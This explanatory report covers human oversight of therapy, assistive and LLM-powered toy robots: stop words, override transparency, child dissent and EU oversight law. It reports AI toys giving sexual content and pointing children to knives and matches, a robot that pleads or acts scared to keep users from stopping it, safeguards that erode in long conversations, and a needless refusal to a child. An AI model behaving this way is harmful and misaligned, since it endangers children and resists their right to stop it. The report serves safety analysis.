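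Recognition of children's speech has improved since, though unevenly. Researchers usually report the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. According to the review *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025), the best of an older set of models had an error rate of 57.8% in preschool classrooms. A newer method that first detects who is speaking and then uses Whisper, a speech recogniser from OpenAI, reduced this to about 15%.

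Xu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions*, found much higher rates, even after training Whisper further on conversations between children and adults:

| Recordings | Errors, children | Errors, adults |
|---|---|---|
| Preschool classrooms, microphones worn by teachers and children | 15.0% | 14.7% |
| Play with an adult, ages 3 to 5 | 48.4% | 19.8% |
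| Interviews from autism assessments, ages 3 to 13 | 35.0% | 8.4% |

The figures in the last two rows, from Xu and colleagues, also include words that the software attributed to the wrong speaker, but these add only one or two percentage points. The body-worn microphones probably explain much of the better result in the first row. A clip-on microphone might therefore help more with detecting a stop word than better software would, if the child tolerates wearing one.

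In the autism assessments, the error rate was about 33% for children with milder autistic behaviour and about 40% for those with more severe behaviour. The assessment is meant for children who speak fluently, so many of the three- to six-year-olds in a trial like DREAM's would be harder to understand. Language also affects accuracy. In *Arabic Little STT* (2025), the best version of Whisper had a 66% error rate on Arabic-speaking children.

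Detecting one known word is easier than transcribing a conversation. Kutum, Sinha and colleagues (2025) trained keyword-spotting software only on adult speech and tested it on children reading aloud (*Zero-Shot KWS for Children's Speech using Layer-Wise Features from SSL Models*). With 30 keywords, such as "seven" and "yellow", the software missed 8.3% of words from children aged four to six and about 5% from older children. With an older representation of the sound, it missed 68% of the youngest group's words.

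This is a big improvement, but a child reading from a page in a quiet room is a best case. The youngest group also triggered so many false alarms that the system scored slightly below zero on a formula like the one above, which is worse than a system that never detected anything would score. It is therefore reasonable to plan for a 30% miss rate with an upset four-year-old in a clinic, although nobody in these studies measured that.

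### Choosing a word and coping with noise

A good stop word is easy for the child to pronounce, long enough to sound distinctive and rare in ordinary conversation. "Go" is too short and too common. "Pineapple" works better in English, except in therapy that involves toy fruit. The robot's script should never contain the stop word.

A frightened child is more likely to shout "no" or "stop" than a rare code word. The robot should respond to those words too, at least by pausing, even though children also say them in play. The code word can then be the one that always ends the session. If a therapist taught a child to say "pineapple" but ignored "no", the child would learn that ordinary refusals don't count.

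Some autistic children repeat what they have just heard, which clinicians call echolalia. If the therapist explains that "pineapple" stops the robot, the child may repeat the word without wanting the robot to stop. But echoed speech can also carry meaning. A child who repeats "all done", a phrase she usually hears at the end of a meal, may want the session to end. Software can't reliably tell the difference, so the robot should pause while the therapist finds out what the child means.

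Staff can test the stop word by having the child say it in several sessions, from where she normally sits. After twenty tries without a miss, the true miss rate could still be about 14%. Two misses in the first five tries would be enough reason to choose another word or another kind of signal.

Other voices interfere more than steady noise. In Kutum and colleagues' test, the score across all ages was 0.69 without added noise. It fell to 0.52 with car noise and to −1.38 with crowd noise, although the child's speech was about three times as powerful as the noise in both cases. A robot's fan may therefore interfere less than a sibling talking in the same room.

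The robot's own voice is a particular problem because its loudspeaker is close to its microphones. Some robots stop listening while they talk to avoid responding to themselves, so a child can't interrupt them. Software can subtract the robot's known speech from the recording, but works imperfectly in a room with echoes. Xu and colleagues left overlapping speech out of their data, so their error rates don't cover a child shouting over the robot. Whisper can also produce words when nobody is speaking, and one of these could be the stop word.

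Speech should therefore not be the only way to stop a robot. Some users can't speak, and others lose their words when they are upset. Even a correctly recognised word has to pass through software that may have failed, unlike the signal from a hardware stop. A stop word is still a useful extra. It is most dependable for the therapist, whose speech the software recognises far better than a child's, and it leaves her hands free. A sensible precaution is to let anyone stop the robot by voice but require a physical control to restart it.

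### Should the child notice an override?

Esteban and colleagues left open whether to hide overrides behind code words, but they saw an advantage in overriding the robot openly. The child could then understand that the therapist had overruled the robot, and that a robot can make errors "just like any other social agent".

Children benefit from seeing the robot's errors corrected openly. If the robot praises the wrong child and the therapist says "Oops, the robot got mixed up, let's help it", the child sees a mistake calmly corrected and learns not to believe everything the robot says. Openness also matters for trust, because a child who later finds out that her therapist was secretly directing the robot may wonder what else the adults are hiding.

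The reason to hide an override is to keep the session going. A child who finds changes upsetting may cope with a robot that moves smoothly to another game but not with one that an adult interrupts. Explanations can also distract. The 2016 draft cites research by Pop and colleagues, who proposed that telling autistic children how the robot works would draw their attention away from the therapy. This seems plausible for children who love to find out how machines work, but they may also be the most likely to discover the code.

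The draft accepted some concealment as clinically justified, provided that the parents knew. It also reproduced the American Psychological Association's rules, which allow researchers to deceive participants only if the study has significant value and no honest alternative is feasible. Researchers may not deceive people about anything likely to cause severe distress, and they must explain the deception as early as feasible. An honest alternative seems feasible for some children, because researchers at the University of Hertfordshire deliberately showed children that remote controls move their robot KASPAR.

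At DREAM's 2017 public workshop, participants worried that the robot's users might not know about a person behind the scenes. An article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2020) argued that using social robots ethically requires transparency. It criticised DREAM for not examining the aims of applied behaviour analysis, the reward-based training behind the project's exercises, and said this omission left the robot's "controlling element" hidden.

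The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Hiding one correction is a much smaller deception than hiding the fact that anybody can correct the robot. A therapist can tell the child at the start, "I can help the robot choose what to do." After that, she needn't announce every small change, just as a teacher doesn't explain each change to a lesson plan. If the child notices an override or asks about it, the therapist should give a short, truthful answer. Safety stops should always be visible to the child, who needs to see that an adult can stop the robot.

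Many overrides do not need a code word. If the therapist rejects a proposal on a screen before the robot acts, the child sees nothing unusual and nobody has to disguise the correction. Code words are useful mainly for changing something the robot is already doing when the therapist has no screen to hand. However, they depend on speech recognition, and a visiting parent could trigger one by accident, for example with a remark about the weather. A small button in the therapist's pocket would be just as discreet and more reliable.

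### Assent, dissent and the right to leave

A small child cannot legally consent to research, so her parents consent for her. Researchers normally also seek the child's own agreement, called assent. Under United States rules, assent means affirmative agreement, and "mere failure to object" doesn't count. By contrast, a supervised robot usually treats the therapist's silence as approval. That may be acceptable for a trained adult watching a screen, but a robot should not treat a child's silence as agreement.

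Dissent is the child's refusal, before or during the session. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's principles for medical research, says researchers should respect the dissent of people who cannot give informed consent. The American rules allow an exception when a study offers an important direct benefit available only in the research. Parents can likewise insist on a vaccination that a child doesn't want.

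That exception is hard to justify for a therapy robot. In DREAM's clinical trial, children did equally well in conventional therapy, so a child who dislikes the robot can work with a person and lose little or nothing.

The right to leave also depends on the room. The child should have a path to the door that isn't blocked by the robot or a table, and somewhere pleasant to go. During DREAM's experiments in Romania, researchers noticed that the children tried to keep their parents close. For many children, leaving will mean going to a parent, so leaving is harder if the parent is waiting two floors away.

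Adults should agree on how they will respond to common signs before the session, since it is tempting to explain them away once it has begun:

| Sign | A cautious response |
|---|---|
| Looks away briefly | Wait. She may be thinking or resting. |
| Turns her body away, or pushes the robot or toy away | Pause the robot and invite her back once. If she turns away again, end the activity. |
| Doesn't answer | Don't take it as a yes. Offer a choice she can make by pointing. |
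| Cries, covers her ears or tries to leave | Stop the robot at once and look after her. Do not resume unless she clearly wants to. |

The thresholds in this table are a matter of judgement. A child who needs time to think would never finish an activity if every glance away ended it, but a robot that kept inviting her back would be persisting after a refusal, which Esteban and colleagues said it must not do.

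The signs are also ambiguous. Some autistic people avoid eye contact while listening closely, and in some cultures children look away from adults out of respect. One mother told DREAM's researchers that her daughter responded so little to sounds that doctors tested her for deafness, and found that her hearing was better than average. Another interviewee described a boy who hit someone for saying hello because his taxi driver had upset him that morning.

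A lack of protest is weak evidence that a child is content, especially if her therapy rewards compliance. According to the critique in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, such therapy can remove repetitive, self-soothing movements without anyone asking why the child makes them. The parents interviewed for DREAM had mixed views of this therapy. Even if the criticism is too sweeping, a child who has spent years earning rewards for doing as she is told may find it hard to refuse a robot.

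A child's enthusiasm for a robot can also mislead. *Ethical Considerations in Designing and Testing Robots for Children in Educational Settings* (Arriaga, Neto and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which children watched robots exclude another child from a ball game. The children recognised the exclusion, and it harmed their own sense of belonging and control, yet they still wanted to play with the same robots. A therapist should therefore not rely only on whether a child wants to come back.

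### Do children use a stop when they have one?

Telling a child that she may stop doesn't ensure that she will when she wants to. In studies of children aged 7 to 12 that Rona Abramovitch and colleagues published in 1995, children were more likely to stop taking part in research if the experimenter said she wouldn't be upset if they stopped. A child may understand the rule but not want to disappoint an adult.

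A robot can add to this pressure. In 2018, Aike Horstmann and colleagues had a NAO robot beg some adults not to switch it off. Of the 43 people who heard the plea, 13 left it on. These adults knew the robot was a machine, but most small children would be less sure. The 2016 white book advised that a robot should not try to get a child to act by expressing distress, for example by saying "I am hurt, can you help me?" For the same reason, a robot should not sulk when a child ends a game.

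Neither study gave young autistic children a stop control for a therapy robot, so it is unclear how many would use one. Practice should help. The therapist can begin with a game in which the child makes the robot dance and then stops it, using a word, a picture card or a large button. Each time, the robot stops promptly and says something neutral, such as "Okay, I've stopped." Some children will stop the robot over and over for fun. That may slow the first session, but it shows them that the control works and lets staff see which signal each child finds easiest.

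The adults have to respect the control too. If the therapist restarts the robot straight away because only two exercises are left, the child will learn that stopping it is pointless. Arriaga and colleagues note a different problem for teachers, who often know too little about how a robot works to step in when something goes wrong.

### How well machines detect distress

Ideally, software would detect a child's distress even if she did not signal it. In 2018, Ognjen Rudovic and colleagues tested this kind of software on 35 autistic children in Japan and Serbia during therapy exercises with the NAO robot. It used video, sound and wristband signals to estimate mood and engagement, and adapted its estimates to each child. Its ratings correlated at about 0.6 with those of human experts, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Experts' ratings usually correlate with each other at only 0.5 to 0.55.

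The software therefore did about as well as the people it learned from, but those people often disagreed, and more data would not fully solve that problem. Mild boredom is also much more common in therapy than panic, so software can get a good average score after training on very few examples of panic, the state that matters most.

In a 2023 study of 70 autistic young people in psychiatric hospitals, body signals recorded by a wristband helped software predict aggressive outbursts three minutes ahead. The software would rank a moment before an outburst as riskier than an ordinary moment about 80% of the time. That would be useful to a nurse who can check on a patient, but it is too inaccurate to control a robot by itself.

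Even a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when distress is rare. Suppose software checks a child for distress once a minute for 20 minutes, and it correctly flags 80% of distressed minutes and wrongly flags 10% of calm ones. If the child is distressed for one minute, the software will give an average of 0.8 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so about seven in ten alarms will be false.

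The robot can still respond to such a detector by pausing and alerting the therapist, but it should never use the detector to overrule a refusal. If a child walks off, that counts as a refusal, even if the software rates her as calm and engaged.

### People who cannot speak or press a button

Assistive feeding robots bring a spoon or fork to the mouth of someone who can't use their arms. The users are often adults who know what they want but have difficulty communicating it quickly enough. A stop word works especially badly here because the person may have a mouthful of food when the robot makes a mistake.

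Controls can use whatever movement the person has. Obi, a commercial feeding robot, lets people choose food and ask for a bite using switches operated by foot or head. Other people might use a puff of air or an eye tracker. The best choice can vary with the situation. In a 2020 study of people with limited mobility, Tapomayukh Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that participants preferred voice control when eating alone but a web interface when eating with others. People may hesitate to use a stop command that interrupts the conversation at every meal.

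A robot needs to move slowly if its stop control takes time to register a command. An eye tracker may need the user to look at a "stop" symbol for a full second so that it doesn't react to a passing glance. In that second, an arm moving at 10 centimetres per second would travel 10 centimetres, enough to push a fork into someone's throat, while an arm moving at 2 centimetres per second would travel only 2 centimetres. The robot should therefore slow down near the face and use a soft utensil that gives way.

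A safer design treats a lack of response as refusal, as researchers do when working with children. The arm waits outside the mouth and moves in only while the person gives a clear signal, such as holding their mouth open towards the spoon. If they close it, turn their head or stop responding, the arm stays where it is or backs away. The robot will sometimes wait when the person is ready to eat, which is frustrating, and it may mistake a yawn for a request.

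Once the utensil is in the mouth, the robot also has to interpret force. Rajat Kumar Jenamani and colleagues at Cornell University built a feeding arm that continuously tracks the mouth and is designed to distinguish a muscle spasm from a deliberate bite or a push with the tongue. They tested it with 13 people in 2024. The distinction matters because pulling a fork out against clenched teeth could injure someone, and so could holding it still during a spasm.

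Some people can't make any movement reliably, or have dementia and may forget what the spoon is for. They need a carer within arm's reach who knows how they refuse food and can move the feeding robot away by hand. Carers who feed people themselves learn to recognise a slight tightening of the lips or a delay in swallowing. If a robot takes over the feeding and the carer leaves the room, those signs may go unnoticed.

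## Robots and toys that generate their own speech

In DREAM, therapists could read every line NAO might say to a child before the child arrived. Many newer robots and toys use a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, which composes each reply after the child has spoken. These robots and toys can answer questions that nobody foresaw, but a therapist or parent has no script to approve.

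A person could check each reply before the robot says it, but the child would have to wait. Adults read about four words a second, so a 25-word reply takes roughly six seconds to read and perhaps another second to judge. In a session with 60 replies, the child would wait about seven minutes in total. People in conversation usually leave gaps of well under a second, so many children would give up or start talking again. A supervisor could instead approve a short summary, such as "comfort her, then suggest drawing", but nobody would have checked the wording, which is often what causes harm.

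Mattel's Hello Barbie, a talking doll from 2015, let children say anything to it but answered only with lines that people had written. Software on the company's servers picked the most suitable of several thousand lines. A current language model would choose much better, and an adult could still read every possible answer in advance. Such a doll would be less fun to talk to than one that generates its own speech, and approving its lines wouldn't protect children's privacy. Mattel withdrew Hello Barbie after a backlash over hacking and the recording of children.

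### Tests of AI toys

Toys are the easiest talking robots to test because anyone can buy one. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested four in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report for the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group. They set the user's age to five where the toy allowed it, asked about sex, drugs, violence and dangerous objects, and kept some conversations going for up to an hour. One toy, Robot MINI, could not stay connected to the internet long enough for a full test.

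Three toys that generate their own speech, Kumma, Miko 3 and Grok, usually avoided questions about sex and drugs early in a conversation. Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singaporean company FoloToy that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, did much worse in long conversations. When a researcher mentioned "kink", the bear explained the idea, listed varieties and asked which sounded most fun. In other conversations it raised sexual scenarios that the researcher hadn't mentioned. It also said where to find knives, pills and matches. Miko 3, a small wheeled robot for children aged five to ten, suggested looking for matches "in the kitchen drawer or near the fireplace". Grok, a stuffed rocket from the company Curio, refused to answer most such questions but did say where to find plastic bags.

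The researchers also told the toys that they were leaving. Miko 3 sometimes said goodbye politely, but once it showed a scared expression, shook its body and suggested another activity, which a child who wants to stop would have to resist by herself.

PIRG tested seven toys in 2026. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) and ConsumerAffairs' *These popular Christmas toys could put your kids at risk* give the main results:

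| Toy | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|
| GoLabs AI Panda | Gave sexually explicit answers, ten places to find knives and instructions for lighting a match |
| Alilo Smart AI Bunny | Gave sexually explicit answers for the second year running, and said where to find bleach and knives |
| Ebloma ILY Yeti | Mostly avoided mature topics but suggested where to find dangerous objects |
| Ropet Kamomo | Took photos unexpectedly, even in a mode meant to prevent it |
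| Curio Grok | Listened to nearby conversations whenever it was on |
| FoloToy Kumma | Cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones |
| Miko 3 | Improved, and parents could now switch off its chatbot |

Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) covers Miko 3 and two soft toys, Grem and Bondu. Testers used accounts set to ages 6 to 13 and rated 27% of the toys' replies unsuitable for children. Later in 2026, the organisation tested five toys with more than 600 prompts, and all five failed its safety checks, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Pulls AI Toys After 'Chucky-Like' Accidents Expose Disturbing Dangers*.

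The testers deliberately asked about sensitive subjects, so the 27% doesn't show how often a child at play would hear something unsuitable. Common Sense Media contrasts it with a poll in which only 4% of parents whose children used AI toys reported an inappropriate remark, and concludes that the true rate is much higher. But the two figures can't be compared directly, because one is a share of replies and the other a share of families. The poll's finding that 33% of these parents weren't sure whether the toy had said anything inappropriate is more informative.

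In Newsmax's *AI Toys Look for Bright Side After Troubled Start* (2026), FoloToy's chief executive objected that PIRG's testers "used some words children would not use". The objection is fair for "kink", but any five-year-old might ask where the matches are. The toys' answers also vary from one attempt to the next. In WSB-TV's *‘Would you like to learn how matches work?’*, the Alilo bunny refused to tell a producer where to find matches. When a reporter asked a similar question another time, it suggested a kitchen drawer near the stove and offered to explain how matches work. A parent who tries a toy once and gets a sensible refusal therefore learns very little about how it will answer next time.

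### How the makers responded

OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access to its models after the 2025 report. According to *AI-powered children's toys are here, but are they safe?* (Bacon, 2025), FoloToy withdrew its AI toys but put the bear back on sale before the end of the month, after what it called a rigorous review. The company also moved to a more advanced OpenAI model, which may explain much of the improvement in 2026.

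Alilo also promised a rigorous review after the first tests, but its bunny failed again a year later. Curio told Klein (2026), in *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’*, that it designs its toys around parental permission and control. The makers of Bondu and Miko 3 did not reply. Miko later told Giella (2026), in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*, that its robot beats leading general-purpose models on the company's own child-safety tests, which outsiders cannot check from the statement alone.

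Retailers have moved faster than most makers. By early December 2026 Amazon had removed toys from eight brands, including Miko and Curio, and said brands must get approval before selling AI toys. Giella quotes a campaigner who complains that Amazon has not explained how approval will work.

### What can replace a script

A designer can instruct the model to discuss only certain topics, such as dinosaurs or the exercise in progress. This works best when the task is so narrow that an off-topic reply is easy to recognise. For a general companion, the boundary between allowed and forbidden topics is vague. Curio tells parents in its app that its toys don't discuss adult themes, violence or politics, but its rocket toy talked about the glory of dying in battle in Norse mythology. Miko's app lets parents block up to 15 words or phrases, but few parents would anticipate which ones to block, and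 a model can describe almost anything without using a particular word.

A second program, or filter, can read each reply before the robot speaks and replace it if it looks harmful. Suppose one reply in 200 is bad and the filter catches 95% of those. In a session of 60 replies, the model produces 0.3 bad ones on average and 0.015 get past the filter, or about one every 67 sessions. If the filter also blocks 2% of good replies, the child gets about one needless refusal per session.

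A filter does worse than this if it misses the same problems as the model. It also has trouble with replies that are harmful only because of who hears them. "Look under the kitchen sink" is a good answer for an adult who wants a plastic bag but could endanger a three-year-old. Mishearing is another problem. When researchers said "Hey Miko, dance", Miko 3 sometimes heard the name of a shooting game for people aged 17 and over and described a dance in the game. The reply contained nothing violent for a filter to detect.

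Needless refusals can do harm too. Researchers at Cambridge University watched young children play with Gabbo, another Curio toy. According to The Week's *Why AI-powered toys are ringing alarm bells*, when a five-year-old told Gabbo "I love you", the toy replied with a reminder to "ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided". The reply reads like a safeguard written for adults, and a sensitive child could easily take it as a rebuke.

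A second model can monitor the whole conversation and end it or alert an adult. This can catch a conversation that gets worse in small steps, which a filter that checks one sentence at a time can miss. Kumma's conversations worsened over many turns, so a monitor might have stopped them well before the worst replies.

However, the alert has to reach somebody. Common Sense Media tested the alerts in ChatGPT for Teens, a chatbot rather than a toy, with more than 4,000 prompts. Testers posed as teenagers in crisis, but no parent account received an alert within an hour, according to Mint's *Is OpenAI's 'ChatGPT For Teens' Unsafe?*. KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputes the method and says the link between accounts takes several hours to activate. Even if OpenAI is right, a family relying on the alerts in those first hours would have had no way of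 knowing that they weren't working yet.

Olli, a company that supplies AI for toys, alerts parents when someone says an inappropriate word or phrase. This is simpler and probably more predictable, but it will miss a child who describes being hurt in ordinary words.

Curio's app shows parents a full transcript of the conversation as it happens, and Murray and colleagues found the text reasonably accurate. A parent can catch things that no filter detects, such as a private family matter or a false statement about the child's illness. But an hour of talk at 130 words a minute is 7,800 words, which takes about half an hour to read, so most parents will skim or stop reading. Those who read the transcript later can only talk to the child about what she has already heard.

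Transcripts also include the secrets a child tells the toy. In KTVU's *Experts warn against AI toys for kids*, Curio said it keeps transcripts for 90 days and deletes them sooner on request. Miko's app gave parents only a summary, which showed 19 minutes of use in a week when the testers had used the robot for over an hour.

**Session limits** should help, because safeguards tend to weaken as conversations get longer. In PIRG's 2026 tests, the Alilo bunny's safeguards began to fail after about 20 minutes and the GoLabs panda's after 30 to 40, according to KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*. A 15-minute limit would have ended both conversations in time, but only if the toys also forgot them. The panda could resume a conversation a month later, and turning it off and on again didn't restore its safeguards. An older brother could therefore weaken the panda's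 safeguards in a long conversation and leave them weakened for a three-year-old.

Elaves, a Turkish company, says conversations with its language-teaching toy are short and reset regularly. That is a better design, provided the limit works. Murray and colleagues paid for a Miko subscription and set a 30-minute daily limit, but the robot kept going past it because the limit applied only to part of the phone app.

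**Remote disabling.** A company can switch off a feature in every toy at once when it discovers a fault. The supplier of the model can also cut off a toy maker, as OpenAI did when it suspended FoloToy. But somebody first has to notice the fault, and in FoloToy's case an outside group found it by talking to a teddy bear for an hour. Parents also need a way to turn a toy off remotely, which none of the toys that PIRG tested in 2025 gave them. Since then, Miko has added a setting that disables the chatbot but keeps the ready-made games and stories.

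A sensible maker would combine a narrow purpose, a filter, a monitor, short sessions with no memory between them, and an off switch for parents. Each would catch some of the problems the others miss, but none of them lets a parent know in advance what the toy will say.

### Trials with a person in the room

The Cambridge researchers watched children play with Gabbo with a parent present. The toy did not talk about drugs or sex, but an Ars Technica article reposted on SoylentNews describes subtler failures that interrupted play. Gabbo talked over the children and missed their interruptions, and they had trouble taking turns with it. It also suited one child at a time, although children of that age usually want to play with other people.

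An adult in that position can explain a strange reply, comfort the child or take the toy away, but can't change what the toy says next. That is much less control than a DREAM therapist had, but it would have been enough to deal with most of what went wrong.

The 2025 study of emotion co-regulation tested MiRo-E, an animal-like robot equipped with a language model, with two pairs, each made up of a parent and a neurodivergent child. Operators set the robot's goals. A trial with two families is too small to show that this amount of supervision is safe, though it can reveal design problems.

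Older people have mostly met such robots in demonstrations. In 2024 Bahar Irfan and colleagues in Sweden showed 28 older adults a companion robot that used a language model, and discussed everyday situations with them. The participants wanted the robot to remember earlier conversations, but also wanted control over what it had learned about them. Memory complicates safety, since it allowed the panda's faults to persist, but a robot that forgets a lonely person every evening may upset them more than it helps. One participant in the wellbeing-robot workshops that Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues describe in *Who Owns The Robot?* expected people to feel disappointed if they had to explain again who they were.

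For therapy, a button that silences the robot mid-sentence seems more practical than a veto. A 25-word reply takes about ten seconds to say, so a therapist who presses the button after three seconds stops most of it. When she doesn't press it, the conversation flows normally. She can't take back what the robot has already said, so the button works better against rambling or confusing replies than against a single cruel word.

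### Remote staff in the home

Some home robots are supervised by a person the user never meets. In October 2025 the robotics company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid for household chores. When NEO can't do a chore by itself, a 1X employee can see through its cameras and take control. The company said owners would decide when this happened, could mark areas as off limits, and could have software blur people in the picture. When Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried NEO that autumn, a person controlled it for every task she saw.

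Remote staff can rescue a robot that is stuck, but they also see into bedrooms and bathrooms. Contracts and settings reduce this privacy risk but don't remove it. In 2022 MIT Technology Review reported that images from test versions of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, including one of a woman on a toilet, had reached social media through contractors labelling them. A physical shutter is more dependable than a setting because it still blocks the camera when the setting fails, as Ropet's photo-blocking mode did. Miko told OPB that its robots have a shutter that parents can close over the camera (*Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI*, 2025).

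With a vulnerable user, privacy and safety can conflict. If the software blurs an elderly woman's image, the remote worker can't see her face well enough to notice pain. It's also unclear whose permission counts. Her son may approve the sessions from another city, while she has forgotten that the robot has cameras. She should be able to stop the robot from where she sits, without an app, and the remote worker should not be able to override her. The worker also needs to know whom to call if she falls.

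### When the connection or the company fails

A toy that loses its connection may go quiet, as Robot MINI did. A lost connection could be dangerous for someone who depends on a robot for reminders or to fetch medicine, so those functions should run on the robot itself. A robot that remote staff are moving also has to reach a safe state when the connection drops.

Moxie is the best-known case of a robot's maker failing. The American company Embodied made the small companion robot for children aged five to ten with behavioural or developmental disorders. *Social and Emotional Skills Training with Embodied Moxie* (Hurst, Clabaugh and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that processed video on board and used cloud computers only when needed. The paper reports significant improvements in 12 children after six weeks. Parents got weekly progress reports through an app. In the accompanying story,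 Moxie's mission was to learn how to be a good friend, with the child as its mentor.

Embodied later made Moxie's conversation depend on language models in the cloud. In December 2024 the company told owners that a funding round had fallen through, that it was closing, and that the robots, which cost about $800, would stop working. Parents had to explain to their children why their robot friend would stop talking. The company later released software that let technically skilled owners run a server at home, which kept some of the robots working.

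The more a robot encourages attachment, the more its maker should plan for the end of its service. Embodied could have published the server software at the start or set money aside to keep the service running for a few months after it closed. A clinic that buys a cloud-based robot should ask which functions will still work without the cloud, and tell children when introducing the robot that it may not always be available.

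### Is full autonomy still technically unrealistic?

Much of the technical argument that Esteban and colleagues made for supervision in 2017 is now out of date. Current language models work in many languages, follow a child's rambling story and answer questions that no scriptwriter expected. Toys with such models already hold fully autonomous conversations with children without anyone watching, but it is still unclear how reliable this autonomy is.

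The toy tests probably understate what the best models can do. Kumma ran on GPT-4o when it failed, and the Alilo bunny's box lists GPT-4o-mini. Both models date from 2024. Kumma improved after its maker changed models, which suggests that some of the worst failures came from cheap or outdated technology and careless design. In CBS News' *Some AI toys may not be safe for kids*, R.J. Cross, who ran PIRG's tests, says many developers don't know how to adapt an adult chatbot for children.

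Fluent speech doesn't make a robot's movements safe. A robot that lifted a patient four times a day and succeeded 99% of the time would fail about once every 25 days, and a single failure could break the patient's hip. A small therapy robot's task is easier because it can play movements that engineers have already tested.

The claim that operating without a supervisor is "technically unrealistic" is therefore no longer a good reason to require one for a short spoken exercise with a child who talks clearly. It is still a good reason for robots that touch or lift people, and for children who show distress without words. Trials would have to settle the cases in between. The toy tests can't replace those trials, because in most of the tests an adult was trying to make the toy fail.

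### Which reasons for supervision survive

Models will still make rare errors however good they get. Miko claims to have sold more than 700,000 robots, according to SoylentNews. If each made 100 replies a day and one reply in a million were harmful, children would hear 70 harmful replies a day. A person watching a single robot would wait 27 years on average to see one, and would stop paying attention long before then. Rare errors are therefore a weak reason to put a person next to each robot, and a better reason to monitor every robot with software and remove dangerous abilities altogether.

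Clinical responsibility is a better reason for human supervision. A language model can suggest that a child is ready for a harder exercise, but the clinician, not the model, can be held accountable to her parents if the treatment harms her. The clinician also has a duty to ask whether the conversations are helping at all. This doesn't require reading each sentence as it is generated, but the clinician must know the child, see enough of the sessions to judge them, and be able to end them.

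Attachment becomes more of a concern as robots improve. Cross told Ars Technica that toys cause one kind of problem when the technology fails and another when it "gets too good" and a toy acts as if it wants to be the child's best friend. In Common Sense Media's poll, 56% of parents said they did not want AI toys to act as companions. A supervisor who only looks for bad replies won't notice growing attachment, because every reply may be kind. Designers can do more than supervisors by not having the robot claim feelings or plead with a child to stay. A lonely adult who knows what the robot is may reasonably want its company, and nobody should use supervision to prevent that.

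Many vulnerable users also can't challenge what a robot says. Common Sense Media found that the toys sounded confident when they were wrong. Most adults can look up a doubtful claim or ask a friend. A five-year-old will often believe it, and a person with dementia may forget what the robot said but stay worried all evening. A more accurate model will make fewer mistakes, but it won't make the listener better at spotting them. Someone who knows the user needs to be close enough to hear a mistake and correct it in time.

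## What laws and standards require of human control

European law has no single set of rules for supervised robots. A maker's obligations depend mainly on whether it sells the robot as a machine, a toy or a medical device. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds requirements for some of the robot's software. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the most important of these requirements because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

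The position in December 2026 is as follows:

| Rule | Robots it covers | Applies from | What the maker must be able to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, ban on exploiting vulnerability | Any robot with AI | 2 February 2025 | No set document; authorities judge what the robot does |
| AI Act, human oversight of listed uses | Robots that recognise emotions, among others | 2 December 2027 | Risk management, technical file, instructions for overseers |
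| AI Act, human oversight of products | Some toys and medical devices | 2 August 2028 | The same, as part of the product's own assessment |
| Machinery Regulation | Most other robots with moving parts | 20 January 2027 | Risk assessment, technical file, CE marking |
| Toy Regulation | Products meant for play by children under 14 | 1 August 2030 | Safety assessment, technical file, digital product passport, CE marking |
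| Medical Devices Regulation | Robots whose makers sell them as treatment | 26 May 2021 | Clinical evidence, risk management and usually an outside certificate |

The CE marking is the maker's declaration that a product meets EU law. Until the new rules apply, makers follow the 2006 directive on machinery and the 2009 directive on toys.

### What Article 14 demands

Makers of "high-risk" AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people in charge must be able to:

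- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- stay aware that they may come to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe state.

These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so Article 14 does not clearly require a veto before each action, and a robot that acts until somebody stops it might also comply. Being able to reverse an output also helps little once a child has heard a cruel remark.

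The clinic has its own duties under Article 26. It must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, follow the maker's instructions, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. A clinic would break the oversight rule if it gave the tablet to an assistant who isn't allowed to end a session, even if the stop button works well.

A maker has these duties even if a therapist is always in charge. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that a high-risk system must have human oversight, and that this oversight does not make the system any less high-risk.

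### Which robots count as high-risk

The AI Act treats some systems as high-risk because of how they are used, including those that recognise emotions from biometric data such as a person's face or voice. DREAM's software for reading children's facial expressions would almost certainly qualify. Software that only checks whether a child copied a gesture probably wouldn't, and software that estimates the child's "engagement" is a borderline case. Since February 2025, the Act has banned emotion recognition in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons.

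A system can also be high-risk because of the product it belongs to. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the AI must be a regulated product itself or a "safety component" of one, and the product must also be of a kind that an outside body must assess. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) dates the draft to 19 May, two months before the Omnibus became law.

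The term "safety component" covers AI that is meant to prevent harm, such as software that stops a robot when someone comes close, and also AI that would endanger people if it went wrong. The draft counts incorrect outputs as a way of going wrong, and psychological trauma as harm if it seriously affects someone's everyday life. The danger has to be more than theoretical. The draft gives software that recommends music in a connected toy as an example of AI that doesn't qualify.

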